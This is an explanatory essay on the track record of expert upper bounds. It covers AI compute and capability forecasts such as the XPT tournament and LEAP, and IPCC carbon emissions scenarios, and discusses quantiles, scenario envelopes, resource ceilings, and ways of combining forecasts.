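# The track record of expert upper bounds in AI compute and capability forecasts

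## What is an expert upper bound, and when has it been exceeded?

An expert upper bound is the highest value that a forecaster or panel presents as plausible for some quantity at a given date, such as world carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 or the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. An exceedance occurs when the outcome is above that value. Forecasters and the people who quote them use "upper bound" for several figures with quite different meanings, so an exceedance can be a serious failure or an ordinary event, depending on which figure was meant.

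In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). One short-run question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university mathematicians. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of doing so by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard that month, scoring 35 of 42 points in grading by the Olympiad's own coordinators, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), *Advanced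 version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

The superforecasters' 2.3% amounts to an upper bound, though nobody in the tournament called it one. They gave progress about a one in 43 chance of being that fast. The gold medal alone is weaker evidence that they were wrong than it seems, because anyone who makes enough well-calibrated 2.3% forecasts will see a few come true, and people remember those. To say more, one has to know what kind of figure the outcome passed, how many other figures it could have passed, and whether those could have failed independently.

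A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

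### Four figures under one name

An upper quantile is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a small, stated chance of exceeding. Of the four figures, it is the only one that gives a low, stated rate of exceedance. For the 95th percentile that chance is 5%, so over many forecasts about one outcome in twenty should exceed it. The forecaster has set the bounds too low if outcomes exceed them more often than that, and too high if outcomes exceed them far less often. If no outcome exceeds the 95th percentile in a hundred separate questions, the bounds are almost certainly too high. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and one forecast is not enough to judge it.

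In one example from the XPT, participants forecast the price of computing hardware, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted their answers into FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, and the upper end of the 90% interval (the median of the participants' own upper-end forecasts) was 1.5 × 10¹⁸. By 2023, an estimate from Epoch, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, had already exceeded this upper quantile. However, the question concerned a chip's retail price at release, and Cotra, whose forecasts Hadshar compared with the XPT's, estimated that large companies pay a half or a third as much. An exceedance counts only if the outcome and the forecast concern the same quantity, and in AI the two often differ slightly.

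How far an outcome exceeds the bound also matters. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in an exercise by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had predicted. That phrase could mean the 96th percentile or the 99.9th. If forecasters are well calibrated, outcomes should reach the 96th percentile or higher about once in 25 forecasts, and the 99.9th or higher about once in 1,000.

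A median forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as not, so exceeding it doesn't break an upper bound. People nevertheless cite exceeded medians as if they were broken bounds. In 2022, XPT superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the compute cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites Epoch's estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train at some point in 2022, and concludes that the XPT forecasters look "quite wrong already". They do look wrong, in the sense that the outcome passed their 2024 forecast in the same year they made it. But the upper end of their interval was $70 million, so on Epoch's estimate the outcome had exceeded only their median by that date.

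A single outcome above a forecaster's median is about as informative as one coin toss. But if ten independent outcomes all exceed their medians, the forecaster is evidently leaning low, because the chance of that with well-placed medians is 1 in 1,024. The upper quantiles may still have been high enough, since a forecaster can set the median too low but still give a range wide enough to contain the outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes this distinction when he scores his own forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The outcome was 5.7%, well above the usual median but inside his interval. Of the five forecasts he counts, three had intervals that contained the outcome, and in the other two progress was much faster than his interval allowed.

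A scenario envelope is the range between the lowest and highest paths in a published set, usually without probabilities. In 1992 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published six emissions scenarios called IS92. Their carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2100 ranged from 4.6 to 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon, or from a third below the 1990 level to six times that level. A 1994 review concluded that there was "no objective basis" for assigning a likelihood to any of the scenarios, so the envelope has no expected rate of exceedance. Emissions of 40 billion tonnes in 2100 would be bad news for anyone who had planned for the envelope as the full range of possible futures. They would also suggest that the IPCC had varied its assumptions too little, and the review did criticise the narrow spread of carbon intensity (carbon dioxide per unit of energy)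 across the six scenarios. But they would not refute a probability, since the IPCC never gave one.

Readers tend to supply the missing probabilities themselves. The scenario IS92a lay in the middle of the range for global emissions, and many climate studies used it alone, as "business as usual". The 1994 review had recommended using the full range and had warned that being central does not make a scenario the most likely. Someone who compares emissions with IS92a and reports a broken bound makes the same mistake as with the $35 million above, and it is slightly worse here because IS92a is not even a median.

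A resource ceiling is a limit that someone derives from what money, power, chips or data could support. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra modelled when the compute to train a "transformative" AI would become affordable. In her model, spending on the most expensive training run doubles about every two years at first, then more slowly, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it grows only as fast as the economy. A correct ceiling should never be exceeded, so a single genuine exceedance shows that at least one of its premises was false.

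The weak point is the word "correct". A country could physically spend 2% of its GDP on a training run. Cotra's cap is partly a forecast, because it rests on a judgement of what companies and governments will be willing to pay, and a cap of this kind could fail even if the resources were counted correctly. It also doesn't prove much when a cap holds, since one set far above the expected path can stand for many years before anyone learns whether it was right. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, 1% is $300 billion, which is three hundred times the $1 billion that Cotra expected the largest run to cost in 2025.

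### Level, growth rate and total

Even once the kind of figure is settled, a forecast can pass on one measure and fail on another. Suppose an upper bound starts at 100 units a year and grows by 10% annually, while the real quantity starts at 130 and grows by 5%. The real quantity exceeds the bound's level at first, but never its growth rate.

| Year | Bound that year | Outcome that year | Bound, total so far | Outcome, total so far |
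|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 121 | 143 | 331 | 410 |
| 8 | 195 | 183 | 1,144 | 1,241 |
| 20 | 612 | 329 | 5,727 | 4,299 |

In year 3 the outcome is above the bound by both yearly level and running total. By year 8 the level has dropped back under the bound, but the total is still over it. By year 20 both are below it. The growth rate never exceeded the bound. A critic writing in year 3 and a defender writing in year 20 could both be right about the same forecast, and a bound that fails for six years, as here, may still hold over twenty. Which measure to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. For climate the running total matters most, because warming roughly follows cumulative emissions. The level matters when forecasting whether any training run will cross a danger threshold, because a single crossing is enough.

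Hadshar notes that some participants in the XPT hardware forecast worked from outdated data and so predicted future prices above those buyers were already paying. Their starting level was wrong, but the growth implied by the superforecasters' medians might still turn out roughly right. Those medians have the price of compute halving every 4.1 years until 2050, so nobody will know for a long time.

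A more striking case is *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI research automates itself and superintelligence arrives within about three years. Many readers treated it as the fast extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the scenario, compared its measurable predictions with events. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd points out that the level of revenue was nevertheless higher than in the scenario, which had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, some 70% more. Neither comparison tests an upper quantile, because the scenario represented its authors' single most likely course of events, not the top of a range.

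### How many exceedances are too many?

If a well-calibrated panel publishes 95th percentiles for 20 quantities, and the outcomes are independent (learning one gives no information about the rest), the chance that exactly k outcomes exceed their 95th percentiles is C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 20. On average, one outcome will. The chance of none is 0.36, and the chance of three or more is about 0.08, so three would not be strong evidence of poor calibration. The chance of six or more is only about 0.0003, so a reader who saw six could safely conclude that the panel had set its bounds too low.

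But if all 20 questions concern AI progress over the same three years, whatever makes one outcome surprisingly high is likely to push up the others. The same few models are tested on all the benchmarks. A larger training run raises compute and spending directly, and it probably raises the scores and time horizons too. In a toy model, there is a 10% chance that the whole field moves much faster than the panel expects, in which case each bound has a 40% chance of being exceeded. Otherwise, each bound has only about a 1.1% chance. The overall chance for any one question is still 5% (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.011), so each forecast is as well calibrated as before, and the average number of exceedances is still one. But the chance of six or more rises from 0.0003 to about 0.09, because a single surprise can push many outcomes past their bounds.

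The possibility of a common surprise makes both six exceedances and a clean record weaker evidence about the panel. If the panel were overconfident, with each bound having a 30% chance of failing, the probability of six or more exceedances on independent questions would be 0.58. Compared with 0.0003 for a well-calibrated panel on independent questions, that favours overconfidence by roughly 1,800 to 1. Compared with 0.09 under the common-surprise model, it favours overconfidence by only about 7 to 1, though adding a common surprise to the overconfidence model would change that ratio again. Six exceedances are therefore still evidence against the panel, but not overwhelming evidence. In the toy model, a common surprise also doubles the chance of no exceedances, from 0.36 to 0.72, so a panel whose bounds all held over one short period may have been forecasting for a period without a surprise.

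A single period of fast progress can't settle whether the right probability for it was 10% or 40%. A good panel might have given it more than a 10% chance, in which case the common surprise doesn't excuse the forecasts.

Todd's account of his own errors fits this picture. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend in AI capabilities since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older one, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, which made several of his forecasts too slow at once. He also says he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. That mistake, too, would distort all his benchmark forecasts in the same direction.

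Superforecasters in the XPT gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the results that occurred on three benchmarks and the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be about 3 in 100,000. If a single cause drove them all, it could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. The forecasts alone are not enough to determine where the true figure lies in that range. The same superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply timid about technology in general. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, but the outcome was $7.50, and they expected machines to capture about thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. These six errors may reflect only two surprises,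 one about AI and one about green technology.

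## How do expert panels set upper bounds?

Expert panels arrive at their highest figures in different ways, and some never decide how likely those figures are. The method partly determines whether a higher outcome counts against the panel. The IPCC writes narratives about the coming century and has modellers turn them into numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the XPT, asks each participant for percentiles and combines the answers. Other forecasters work out what the available money could buy, or describe several possible futures and ask people which is closest.

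### Storylines and models

In 2000 the IPCC replaced IS92 with the scenarios in its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). SRES started from four storylines, or short narratives of how the world might develop. A1 was a world of fast economic growth and new technology, and A2 was a divided world whose population keeps growing. B1 was a world shifting towards services and clean technology, and B2 was a world of local solutions and moderate growth. Each storyline became a family of scenarios.

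Six modelling groups then put numbers to the storylines, producing 40 scenarios. For the scenarios that the IPCC calls harmonised, the groups working on a family all used the same population and gross world product, so the differences came from how each model handled energy and technology. For the rest, each group could interpret the storyline in its own way. The IPCC posted one "marker" scenario online to represent each family, and the marker did not have to be the median. The groups set every scenario to the same emissions for 1990 and 2000.

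The top of the range is the highest result the models produced under the chosen storylines, and nobody had to put a probability on high emissions at any step. The IPCC compared its 40 scenarios with a database of published ones and found that they ran from just above the 5th percentile of that literature to the 95th. These percentiles describe what modellers had published, so they don't imply a 5% chance of higher emissions. The IPCC warned that many of those studies had used IS92a as their reference. If fifty teams start from the same scenario, the published range narrows even though nobody has learned anything new about 2100. The 40 scenarios also don't represent 40 separate opinions, since six groups produced them from four storylines.

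The top of the new range was about a fifth higher than the old one. The IPCC reports that cumulative emissions from 1990 to 2100 reached 2,570 billion tonnes of carbon in the highest SRES scenario, against 2,140 billion in IS92, while the bottom of both ranges was just below 800 billion. It also says the terms of reference ruled out any new policy meant to limit climate change, so all 40 scenarios assume that governments take no further action. If governments do act and emissions still exceed the top of the range, the scenarios were too low by more than the gap shows, because emissions would have been even higher without those policies.

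The IPCC declined to say which of its scenarios were more likely and called them all equally sound. One reason it gave was that very different worlds can produce the same emissions. For example, the A1 and B2 markers reach 13.5 and 13.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100 by different routes, with different total emissions along the way. To estimate the probability of emissions at that level, someone would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes to it, including those nobody had written down. Emissions in the A1 family alone range from the 95th percentile of the literature to just above the 10th, mostly because its scenarios assume that different energy sources will dominate.

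I think of an engineer, though, who has to choose the height of a sea wall.

That engineer needs to know how much weight to give the high scenarios. Without probabilities from the IPCC, the engineer can either design for the middle scenario, as many users of IS92a did, or treat all 40 as equally likely. Equal weights are also a probability judgement, and a poor one, because the answer would depend on how many runs each modelling group submitted. The lack of an objective basis for the probabilities is a weak reason to omit them, since subjective probabilities don't need one, and XPT participants gave them even for human extinction. The better reason is that people would have trusted the IPCC's percentages far more than they deserved.

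### Asking for percentiles

For numerical questions such as the price of computing hardware, XPT participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The 95th is an upper quantile in the strict sense. In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers promised questions with horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

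Accounts of the tournament differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar has the two numbers the other way round. Williams is probably right, because one reader counted 88 superforecasters behind a single forecast on AI catastrophe, and Hadshar lists only 80 in total.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, discussed the questions and agreed on a team forecast. Each team also had to write up the strongest argument for its median and the reasons for any lower or higher forecasts it found plausible. Explaining the higher forecasts is useful for setting upper bounds because it makes people spell out how a high outcome could happen. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants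 changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others.

The workload was also heavy. A participant quoted in *The Extinction Tournament* complained that the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 of them, and 15 numerical questions with five percentiles each require 75 numbers, or more if a question covers several dates. In the discussion under FRI's announcement, another participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback. A commenter there gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts' final bounds come from the half or so who stayed.

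People also find it hard to express small probabilities, such as the 5% chance that an outcome exceeds a forecaster's 95th percentile. In a public survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. An FRI employee guessed, plausibly, that the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views.

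Some of the XPT's own upper quantiles look strange for a similar reason. One question was when at least half of American adults would say that they expected to have no children, or no more, because they worried about the long-term future. Williams reports that the experts' 90% interval ran from 2039 to the year 10²¹⁰. Many forecasters thought it would never happen, but they had to answer with a year, so they had little choice but to enter an enormous number.

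FRI's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about AI since June 2025. To recruit the experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) listed about 4,000 much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Of these, 280, or 7%, had completed at least one survey. The panel has 339 experts in total, probably because it also includes people whom other invitees recommended. The researchers then weighted the answers so that the respondents resembled the original lists in observable characteristics. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater interest in AI among those who agreed to take part.

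Membership also varies from survey to survey. In the second, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters responded, according to *Wave 2* (2025) from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The panel did not repeat any of its original questions until its eighth survey, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so there has been little time to see how the same people revise their forecasts.

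LEAP pays forecasters for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward them most, on average, for reporting what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. However, LEAP asks only for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. One outcome in four should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile, so LEAP doesn't collect an upper bound that outcomes should rarely exceed.

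Its charts make this easy to miss. The band they show runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the experts' median forecasts. The top of the band is the median forecast of an expert who is more bullish than 90% of the panel, and even that expert sees an even chance of a higher outcome. Similarly, 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but the probability the panel as a whole would give such a score could be higher or lower than 23%.

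LEAP also shows its respondents a historical baseline, which helps only if the baseline is right. The baseline for the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI was 2%. A later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the baseline they saw but about four times the revised one. Any expert who forecast by multiplying the baseline would have set every percentile too low, including the highest.

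### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts forecast the same quantity. Their medians are 10, 30 and 100, and their 95th percentiles are 20, 60 and 200. Each forecast is lognormal, so the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The simplest way to get a single upper bound is to take the median of the three 95th percentiles, which is 60.

A panel can also average the experts' probabilities. For any value, it asks each of the three experts how likely the outcome is to exceed that value, then takes the mean of their answers. This gives an equal mixture of the three forecasts, with a 95th percentile of about 155.

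| Expert | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 60 | Chance of more than 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| B | 30 | 60 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| C | 100 | 200 | 89% | 15% |
| Average of the three | | | 31% | 5% |

Under the mixture, the outcome has a 31% chance of exceeding 60, which the first method would give as the panel's 95th percentile. The median of the 95th percentiles describes how uncertain a typical expert is, but leaves out nearly all of the disagreement between experts. For example, C's estimate could rise from 200 to 2,000 without changing the median.

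The mixture would be too wide if each expert knew something the others didn't, because someone who combined their knowledge could be more certain than any of them. But that is hard to believe in this example, where expert A gives an outcome above 100 a chance of about one in 40 million and C thinks it is as likely as not. At least one of them is far too confident, and a reader who can't tell which has good reason to prefer the mixture's wider range.

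The XPT figures in the previous section use the first method. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's median forecasts were more accurate than individuals' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But that result measures accuracy across all 38 questions with known outcomes, and a method can produce accurate central estimates and still produce upper bounds that are too low.

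LEAP uses both methods. Its headline figures are the medians of experts' percentiles, and it separately publishes pooled distributions, which average the experts' full forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts. If the uncertainty and the disagreement both follow bell curves of equal width, the pooled distribution is √2 times as wide as a single expert's. The median expert's 95th percentile then lies 1.16 standard deviations above the centre of the pooled distribution instead of 1.64, so the pooled chance of exceeding it is 12% instead of 5%. For the 75th percentiles that LEAP actually collects, the chance is 32% instead of 25%.

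To build the pooled distributions, FRI also has to assume a shape for each expert's forecast beyond the 75th percentile, because the experts gave no answers there. That assumption can greatly change the upper percentiles. If an expert gives a median of 30 and a 75th percentile of 40, the 95th percentile is about 54 under a bell curve but 93 under a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but much heavier tails. An outcome of 70 would therefore exceed the expert's 95th percentile under the first assumption but not under the second.

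The IPCC's range is an envelope of scenarios rather than a pooled estimate, so a single extreme run can raise its upper end even if few modellers agree with that run.

### Working from a budget

To set a resource ceiling on training compute, a forecaster needs the current cost of the largest training run, how fast that cost is growing, and the most that anyone could or would pay. The forecaster extends the cost at that rate until it reaches the maximum, then holds it there. Multiplying the projected cost by the amount of computation a dollar buys gives the ceiling in FLOP.

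If a training run costs $100 million and the cost triples every year, it takes 6.3 years to grow a thousandfold and reach a maximum budget of $100 billion. If the cost only doubles each year, it takes 10 years. Doubling the maximum budget delays the date by less than eight months in the faster case. The date at which spending reaches the ceiling therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, while the height of the ceiling depends on the budget and the price of compute. Until that date, the ceiling does not affect the forecast, which is just an extrapolation of the growth rate.

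A forecaster can also set the upper bound too low by overestimating the price of compute. If the forecaster uses retail prices and large companies pay less, the same budget buys more computation, and a training run could exceed the published bound without exceeding the budget.

Forecasters who are unsure of a model's inputs sometimes set an upper bound by combining an extreme estimate of each. FRI did this when it put XPT forecasts into Cotra's model. For its most aggressive case, it used the 5th percentile for hardware costs and the 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress, and it treated the result as roughly one end of a 90% interval. That is right only if the three inputs move together. If they are independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the chance of an outcome beyond the combined figure is about 0.2% rather than 5%. The true chance is probably between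 these figures, since an AI boom would raise both spending and research.

### Describing possible futures

LEAP's first survey also asked about overall AI progress by describing three scenarios for the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set in a later survey. In its "slow" scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

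One critic objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, and that anyone who expected no further AI progress had no option to choose. One of LEAP's researchers replied that the question asks for the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That is a fair reading of the question's wording, but respondents may still take a label like "slow" to mean that this much progress is the least they should expect.

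Under the same wording, the rapid scenario covers every outcome faster than its description, so it doesn't set an upper bound. An outcome can also be ahead of the description in software but behind it in robotics, and the respondent then has to decide which matters more.

A second objection led to a correction. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, but the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster could answer 23% because they are sure that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another could give the same answer as an average, because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid and a 77% chance that none will. Only the second forecaster has given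 rapid progress a probability of 23%. By early December 2025, FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

In the 2026 survey, Karger and colleagues asked directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. The survey also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario, which can be used to check upper bounds in a way that a single overall forecast cannot. The experts' typical forecast for annual American economic growth was around 4% in the rapid scenario, compared with a median of 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. If a forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and a median growth rate of 4%, they must believe that growth has at least a 10% chance of exceeding 4%. If they also give 4% as the 95th percentile for growth overall, which implies only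 a 5% chance of exceeding it, their upper bound is too low to be consistent with their other answers.

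## Have carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the highest IPCC scenarios?

World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry have exceeded the highest scenario in only one of the four sets used for the IPCC's reports. They rose a few per cent above the top of the first set, from 1990, but stayed within the other three ranges at least up to 2018. Even so, papers from 2007 onwards gave many readers the impression that emissions had exceeded every scenario the IPCC had considered. In 2026 the researchers preparing the next set dropped the old top scenario because they thought it was too high. Each of the four ranges simply spans the scenarios in its set, with no stated probability that emissions would exceed it.

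### The first two sets

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, used four scenarios, now called SA90: a baseline, a low-emissions path, and two paths with climate policies. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared these and the three later sets with emissions up to 2018. Emissions passed the whole SA90 range after 2000. In the baseline, the highest of the four, emissions grow by 1.7% a year between 1985 and 2020, and actual growth was about 1.8%. Over 35 years that difference adds up to 3 or 4%. This is within the measurement error, since *Recent trends in CO2 emissions* (Le Quéré, Raupach and Canadell, 2010) put the uncertainty in the 2008 figure at about 6% either way.

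This counts as exceeding an upper bound, but a weak one. The baseline was SA90's highest scenario and was labelled "high emissions", but Pedersen and colleagues class it with the middle-of-the-road scenarios of later sets. The IPCC had in effect published a central path and three lower ones. Emissions could also fall below the baseline again, because over the whole century the baseline grows slightly faster than the later middle scenarios.

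The IS92 scenarios, published two years later, had a much higher upper bound, and emissions have stayed well below it. Emissions rose from about 6 billion tonnes of carbon in 1990 to 10 billion in 2018 (about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), or 1.7% a year. That is close to IS92a, which is in the middle of the range.

This is a good result for IS92a, but it covers only the first quarter of the period to 2100. Although emissions were in the middle of the range for the 28 years to 2018, they would reach about 40 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 if they kept growing by 1.7% a year, above the highest IS92 scenario at 35.8 billion. For emissions to end near the middle scenarios, at about 20 billion tonnes, growth would have to average about 0.85% a year from 2018 on.

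The IS92 scenarios were less accurate on the energy mix than on the total. They projected that energy from sources other than fossil fuels would grow by 2.8% to 4.9% a year, but it grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2017. The error had a limited effect on emissions because fossil fuels supplied around 82% of the world's energy throughout that period.

### Fast growth and the SRES range

Emissions grew by only 1.1% a year in the 1990s. *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (Raupach, Marland and colleagues, 2007) found growth of 3.2% a year for 2000–2004, and a second dataset gave 3.3% for 2000–2005. This growth was faster than in A1FI, the SRES scenario in which a fast-growing world economy continues to run on coal, oil and gas. But the level of emissions was close to A1FI's, at the upper edge of the SRES range.

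To find the cause, Raupach and colleagues used the Kaya identity, which splits emissions F into four factors:

F = P × (G/P) × (E/G) × (F/E)

Here P is population, G is world GDP and E is energy use. The four factors are population, income per person, the energy needed per dollar of output, and the carbon emitted per unit of energy. The growth rate of emissions is the sum of the four factors' growth rates.

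Suppose population grows by 1.2% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per dollar falls by 1.6% and carbon per unit of energy falls by 0.4%. Emissions then grow by 1.2% a year. If the two declines stop, emissions growth rises to 3.2%. Something like this happened after 2000. Population and income kept growing at about their earlier rates, but energy per dollar and carbon per unit of energy stopped falling and rose slightly after 2002. A forecaster who predicted economic growth correctly but assumed steady gains in efficiency would have underestimated emissions.

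Other researchers went beyond this finding and claimed that emissions were higher than the values the IPCC had used in its climate projections. Manning, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) disputed this in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios*. Climate modellers had used a small subset of the 40 SRES scenarios, the "illustrative" ones, and recent emissions were within the range of that subset. The confusion arose because Raupach's group had compared emissions with averages across the scenarios in each storyline. Manning and colleagues added that the recession had brought emissions back towards the middle of the illustrative range, and that fluctuations over a few years have little effect on long-term climate change.

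Le Quéré, Raupach and Canadell, who had all worked on the 2007 paper, accepted the main point. They reported that emissions in 2008 were above the average for every storyline but below one of the six illustrative scenarios. That scenario must have been A1B, which had the highest emissions of the six for 2000–2010. This is odd, because A1B assumes a balance of energy sources and should have lower emissions than the fossil-intensive A1FI. Le Quéré and colleagues attributed the anomaly mostly to a bias in one model.

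Emissions therefore stayed below the top of the illustrative range in 2008 because one model's short-term projections were high. Manning's comparison is still the right way to judge whether the IPCC's climate projections started from emissions that were too low, since climate modellers used A1B without correcting its bias. The averages are better for judging what emissions modellers expected from each storyline, and those expectations were too low for every storyline. But the averages aren't upper bounds, because each lies below some of the scenarios that went into it. Emissions could therefore exceed all the averages and remain inside the full range, as they did.

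Growth rates give the same answer. Le Quéré and colleagues calculated that average growth of 3% a year for 2000–2009 was faster than in 35 of the 40 scenarios, or 34 using only the first and last years. Emissions in the SRES scenarios grew by between 1.4% and 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2010, according to *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?* (van Vuuren and Riahi, 2008). Even the 3.3% that had caused the alarm was just inside that range.

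The lowest growth rate in the SRES range, 1.4%, was above the 1.1% of the 1990s, so emissions grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s in every scenario. Most of the modellers still underestimated the acceleration.

Later projections did worse than the SRES scenarios, at least in the short term. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006) compared SRES with data for 1990–2000 and with newer projections, found it largely consistent with both, and saw no need for a big revision. One of the few exceptions they listed was that short-term emissions in the A1 scenarios, the family that includes A1FI, were somewhat higher than in the newer projections. If the IPCC had updated its range in 2005 to match those projections, it might well have lowered the top just as real emissions were catching up with the A1 scenarios.

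### The view over thirty years

To test the scenarios over a longer period, Pedersen and colleagues compared yearly emissions from the Global Carbon Project with each set of scenarios from 1990 on. For energy, GDP and population they compared growth rates, because the scenarios start from different values for the same year. The scenarios give figures only every 5, 10 or 25 years, so the researchers used the compound annual growth rate, which needs only the first and last values: (last ÷ first)^(1/n) − 1, where n is the number of years. For SRES they concentrated on the marker and illustrative scenarios. These span a narrower range than all 40 scenarios, so emissions inside it are also inside the full range.

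A comparison of IPCC scenarios with actual emissions found that the scenarios had not systematically over- or underestimated global emissions. From 1999 to 2012, emissions ran between the medium-high and high paths. From 2013 to 2016, they grew by less than 1% a year, returning them to the middle of the range. Over the whole period, they followed a medium-to-high path, well inside the ranges of the IS92, SRES and later RCP/SSP scenarios.

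Critics first argued that the scenarios were too high, and then, after several years of fast emissions growth, other critics argued that they were too low. The earlier criticism, made in 2003 after slow emissions growth in the 1990s, was that SRES had set emissions too high because its modellers compared national incomes at market exchange rates. That measure makes poor countries look poorer than they do when incomes are compared by what people can buy, so a scenario in which they catch up needs more economic growth and, the critics argued, more energy. Later research found that the choice of measure made no significant difference to projected emissions, and one of the critics accepted that his analysis had been wrong.

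van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *What do near-term observations tell us about long-term developments*, concluded from the historical record that a few years of data are a very poor guide to emissions in the long run. This is a fair defence of SRES against a paper with five years of data, but it works in both directions. If a fast decade doesn't discredit a range that extends to 2100, a slow one doesn't vindicate it either. And someone who had used SRES in 2000 to plan for 2010 would have cared about exactly the fluctuation that the defence sets aside.

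Two large regional errors mostly cancelled out in the global figures. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, emissions grew faster between 1990 and 2017 than in either IS92 or SRES. Within the OECD, they grew more slowly than in any of the SRES scenarios that Pedersen and colleagues examined, and were at the low end of IS92.

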